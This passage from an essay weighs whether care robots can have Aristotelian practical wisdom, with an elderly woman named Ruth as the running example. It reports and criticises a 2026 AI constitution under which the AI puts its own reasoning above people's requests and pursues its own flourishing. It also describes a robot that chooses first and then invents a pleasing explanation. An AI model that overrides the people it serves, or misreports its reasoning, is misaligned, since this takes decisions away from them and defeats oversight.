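| Quickness | Finds a good response unaided and fast | Responding to a thud in the bathroom |
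| Reasoning | Works from known facts to unknown ones | The tablets are new, so they may be too strong |
| Foresight | Directs present actions to a later goal | Charging before the night watch for falls |
| Circumspection | Checks that a plan suits the circumstances | Not discussing her tablets in front of a visitor |
| Caution | Avoids harm that comes mixed with good | Suggesting a walk, but not on icy steps |

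Aquinas includes teachability in prudence because practical situations vary endlessly. Nobody can think them all through alone, especially not quickly, so people need to learn from others, particularly older people who have come to understand what is worth aiming at. He adds that even the learned need this, because nobody is wholly self-sufficient in prudence. Asking Ruth is therefore part of good judgement, even for a robot that usually guesses right.

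But a robot that only asked questions would not be prudent either. Aquinas distinguishes three acts of prudence: taking counsel, judging, and commanding the action. He considers the last the most important. The failings he lists include rushing past deliberation and abandoning a good decision before carrying it out. He also describes a separate ability to judge cases where ordinary rules fail. For example, people should normally return what they were given for safekeeping, but not if the owner is attacking their country.

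Prudence also needs goals. Wojciech Golubiewski writes in his abstract in the University of Gdańsk's *Phronesis in Theory & Practice* (2025) that, for Aquinas, people learn the ends of virtue partly from examples of good action, and prudence would be blind without them. A care robot could take many of its goals from the person it serves, so building one would be a smaller engineering problem than building a complete moral agent. It would still have to recognise what Ruth's goals imply on an evening when she hasn't mentioned them.

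### The case for artificial phronesis

In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, Sullins argues that designers must give social robots phronesis, or practical wisdom, if they are to bring them into daily life. In any social situation a person could do a vast number of things, few of them right, and phronesis lets the person quickly rule out the rest. It can't be a rule of the form "in situation *x*, do *y*", because each important situation comes up only once. A social robot has only its programming and what it has learned from past cases. If neither can supply phronesis, the robot will never have meaningful relationships with people.

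The argument seems to count against human wisdom as well. People also meet each situation for the first time, with only their nature, upbringing and past to go on, and Aristotle thinks that experience makes them wiser. They learn to see how a new case resembles old ones in the respects that matter, and Sullins would need a further reason to think that no machine could learn this. He does allow that one might, since the American philosopher John Dewey tried to ground practical wisdom in nature, and if Dewey succeeded, it may not belong to human beings alone. The prediction of failure also looks too strong for assistive robots, since the reminder robot in New Hampshire helped some couples without anything like practical wisdom.

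In *Artificial consciousness*, Chella (2023) writes that an artificially wise robot would have to understand who is involved and what is at stake, learn new contexts, and improvise on familiar patterns. It would also have to anticipate how people might react and revise its behaviour afterwards.

Polak and Krzanowski (2020), in *Phronetic Ethics in Social Robotics*, propose a high-level architecture for a robot with practical wisdom, though they call many of their ideas speculative. Their companion paper, *Ethics in autonomous robots as philosophy in silico* (2020), derives requirements from Aristotle's account. The robot should learn ethical skill rather than be programmed with it, start from the particular case rather than a general principle, and aim at the good of the people involved rather than its own. The Andersons use cases to learn a principle, whereas Polak and Krzanowski would give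 the particular case precedence over any principle.

They want to develop these abilities in simulation, which is cheaper and safer than letting a robot practise on people. Simulation also forces philosophers to define terms they often leave vague. In *Towards Trusted AI (TAI)* (2021), they add that the robot should keep improving its judgement and be able to justify what it does.

This proposal has drawbacks, some of which its proponents acknowledge. An algorithm can't predict what a robot with phronesis will decide, and the robot's decisions would lack the transparency that engineers usually want. Ruth could accept a wheelchair's refusal at the stairs because she could learn exactly when it would happen. If the wheelchair's judgement changed every week, she would know much less about what she was agreeing to. Fixed rules are better for stairs and stop buttons, even if learned judgement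 is better for deciding when to mention the tablets.

Polak and Krzanowski also call existing robots "ethical zombies", because an ordinary computer program can produce moral behaviour without any mental life. Their own architecture would presumably run on an ordinary computer too, so the same criticism would apply to it.

*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) takes a more hopeful view of learning. It compares machine learning with Aristotle's claim that nature makes people able to receive virtues and habit perfects them. Designers would first build a system that can form dispositions, then let it learn. The paper argues that adding a separate ethics module to a finished robot would probably not work, because moral behaviour depends on the whole system. This argument is persuasive for the part of judgement that is noticing things, since an ethics module can't take Ruth's dizziness into account if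 the robot never detected it.

### An ideal that designers may never reach

In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor defends a weaker position. Phronesis combines general moral understanding, perception of the situation, appropriate emotion, perspective, imagination, deliberation and choice. Vallor holds that artificial agents have none of these, and that the closest they come is AlphaGo's narrow strategic skill at the board game Go. Designing a robot to be wise may therefore seem as absurd as requiring a legal aid program to match a Supreme Court judge.

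Vallor still thinks the ideal is useful, because it gives people grounds for criticising simpler designs. The comparison with AlphaGo now understates what machines can do, since language models can discuss a moral problem in detail. But comparing designs with the ideal works well for simpler robots. The Andersons' robot falls short on perception and imagination when measured against this list, and a designer can see that without believing a wise robot is possible.

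### What the critics deny

A common objection rests on Aristotle's distinction between doing what a virtuous person would do and doing it as a virtuous person does it. To act virtuously, people must know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, act from a firm and lasting character, and have the right feelings. If Ruth falls and her daughter sits up with her, the daughter is worried and stays because her mother matters to her. A robot could keep watch for the same hours and call for help at the same moment, but critics say it would have no worry and no motive of its own. It also has no life to live well, so it can't deliberate from a conception of a good life as a wise person does.

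Recent research makes one premise less secure. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that language models have internal states that work partly like emotions, since changing those states changes what the models do. It is still uncertain how fully these states play the role of emotions. The paper also denies that they amount to character, which requires habit to shape emotions into stable dispositions guided by practical wisdom.

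In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could reliably do what good habits would recommend. This corresponds to what Aristotle calls natural virtue, which they compare to the morality of a nice teenager who means well but can't always tell what an unusual situation requires. Full virtue adds phronesis, which includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead.

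They deny that a machine could take this further step. They argue that the only correct rule for acting wisely is "do what the wise person would do", which is short but doesn't help anyone who isn't already wise. A machine trained on examples learns regularities, but no regularity covers every case. When honesty conflicts with kindness, the machine can only decide arbitrarily which should count for more.

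Part of Groff and Symons's argument is metaphysical. They say that believing in phronesis commits a person to powers that don't reduce to regular sequences of events. Someone who thinks human judgement depends on regular processes in the brain will not accept this, and could reply that a complicated enough machine might judge as well as a person. Their claim about arbitrary weights can be tested. They illustrate it with Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that followed 19 rules and couldn't settle conflicts between them, but later systems may do better.

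### Prudent behaviour without a prudent character

If the objection about feelings and motives succeeds, nobody should call a robot wise or praise its character, but it doesn't follow that the robot will make bad decisions. The logician Selmer Bringsjord similarly holds that engineers can't build a robot that truly has practical wisdom but can build a "zombie" version. Few people would credit a guide dog with a conception of the good life, yet a trained one can disobey at the right moment.

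Groff and Symons's argument does matter for how a machine behaves, because it implies that the machine will sometimes choose wrongly in unusual cases. They conclude that teenage morality isn't good enough for combat or medicine. Most of Ruth's day is less demanding. Many families would leave her with a nice sixteen-year-old for an afternoon if the teenager had a list of telephone numbers and was willing to use it. That willingness is what Aquinas calls teachability, and it can make up for much missing wisdom.

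Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes 900 routine decisions and 100 unusual ones. It gets 2% of the routine ones and half of the unusual ones wrong, which is 68 mistakes. If it recognises 80 of the unusual cases and gets a reliable answer from someone in each, it makes 18 routine mistakes and 10 unusual ones, 28 in all. It avoids more than half of its mistakes without getting any better at deciding what to do in unusual cases itself.

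In the 10 unusual mistakes that remain, the robot noticed nothing odd. For example, it heard a refusal but missed the dizziness. A robot needs some of Aristotle's moral perception just to know when to ask, and the critics are right that this perception is the hardest part to replace.

Character also helps predict how someone will act in new situations. If a carer has treated Ruth well for a year, her daughter can reasonably expect the carer to handle something new decently, because the good behaviour probably comes from concern for Ruth. A robot's good record supports a weaker prediction. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that good behaviour doesn't by itself show that a system has learned the values behind it, and reports direct evidence that a system can have one without the other. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to widen a robot's permissions slowly,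 one kind of task at a time.

### Artificial practical wisdom in 2025 and 2026

Newer proposals break practical wisdom into separate abilities. At the University of Gdańsk conference, Mario De Caro recommended that designers model practical wisdom instead of a long list of virtues, and have the machine judge each case on its details. He uses a model of phronesis (practical wisdom) with four skills: moral perception, deliberation, motivation and the regulation of emotion. Because AI doesn't have emotions, at least not yet, he suggested building on the other three.

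Pipitone, Chella and De Caro (2026), in *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design*, bring the fourth skill back. In their architecture, the robot talks to itself as it decides, putting what matters into words, weighing its options, regulating its emotional responses, and checking that its action matches its judgement. Ruth's robot might say to itself that she has refused twice, that she looked unsteady this morning, and that a third reminder would only annoy her. A person who can hear this can correct the robot, but only if the words guide its action. A robot that chose first and then made up a pleasant explanation would be harder to oversee than a silent one, because people would trust it more.

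*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave nine families of language models a questionnaire about dilemmas and scored them on five virtues, each out of 100. Practical wisdom had the highest average, at 90.4, and temperance the lowest, at 76.9. But a written dilemma already identifies the people involved and what is at stake, whereas Ruth's robot has to work out for itself what is happening in the bathroom. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that practical wisdom includes estimating what a situation calls for, as well as acting well on an estimate that someone else has supplied.

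*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a position paper, proposes something more modest and easier to check. Before a system pursues a goal, it should check the time horizon, everyone affected and any irreversible loss, and one of its components should handle conflicts and escalation. If Ruth's robot were about to throw out some old tablets, these checks would cover whether she might need them next week, whether a visiting child could get at the bin, and whether the rubbish collection was due in an hour. A robot could run these checks without having any character, and they cover much of what Aquinas meant by foresight, circumspection and caution.

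Giving a machine virtues can also make it less willing to defer. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI, based on Books I to IV of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Under this constitution, the AI must never let requests override its own reasoned evaluation, and one article is titled "Deliberate Choice Rather Than Obedience". Helping people is commendable so far as it lets the AI exercise its virtues, and the AI's final goal is its own flourishing. A home robot that followed these principles could overrule Ruth about her newspaper whenever it was confident in its reasoning.

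This result is odd for a theory of good judgement, and probably comes from what the constitution leaves out. Aristotle's main account of practical wisdom is in Book VI, and nothing in Books I to IV was written for an agent whose job is to support someone else's life. Polak and Krzanowski's requirement that the robot aim at people's good solves part of the problem. Aquinas's teachability solves more of it, because a robot can aim at Ruth's good and still be wrong about what her good is.

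### A robot that reasons aloud to improve human care

A robot's reasoning might also make people wiser. *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans* describes an experiment that used a virtual game, in which participants prepared for an important lunch at a nursing home. Each participant set the table for a resident with Alzheimer's disease, while a robot set it for diners without special needs. The robot spoke its inner reasoning aloud in the experimental group and worked as usual in the control group. All participants then completed a questionnaire.

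People who had heard the robot's reasoning showed more empathy and more awareness of which choices suited the resident, even if they had no experience of care. The account describes these results as preliminary and doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference, so readers can't judge how reliable the effect was.

The cause of the care experiment's result is also unclear. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* describes an earlier experiment on trust in which both groups heard short, formal feedback, but only the experimental group also heard friendly, informal comments that expressed the robot's values. The researchers had set the structure of this speech before the experiment. If the care experiment used a similar arrangement, participants may have learned from the extra information or liked a more talkative robot, without becoming better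 at judging for themselves. A fairer comparison would have the control robot give the same information as plain advice. Because practical wisdom ought to last, researchers could then watch how people set the table a month later with no robot present.

That would also address a worry about dependence. Russo (2026) argues in *Implementing Wisdom. Machines, Phronesis, and the Good Life* that machine learning can help people use practical judgement only if they have cultivated their own wisdom in the meantime. If people become wise by making decisions, a new care assistant who always waits for the robot's comments may learn less than one who decides first and then listens.

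The person receiving care may be listening too. If the robot says "her left hand is weak, so I'll put the cup on the right," an assistant could learn something useful about Ruth, but Ruth would hear a machine discussing her weaknesses at her own table. Asking her where she wants the cup would be more respectful, and the assistant could learn just as much from her answer.
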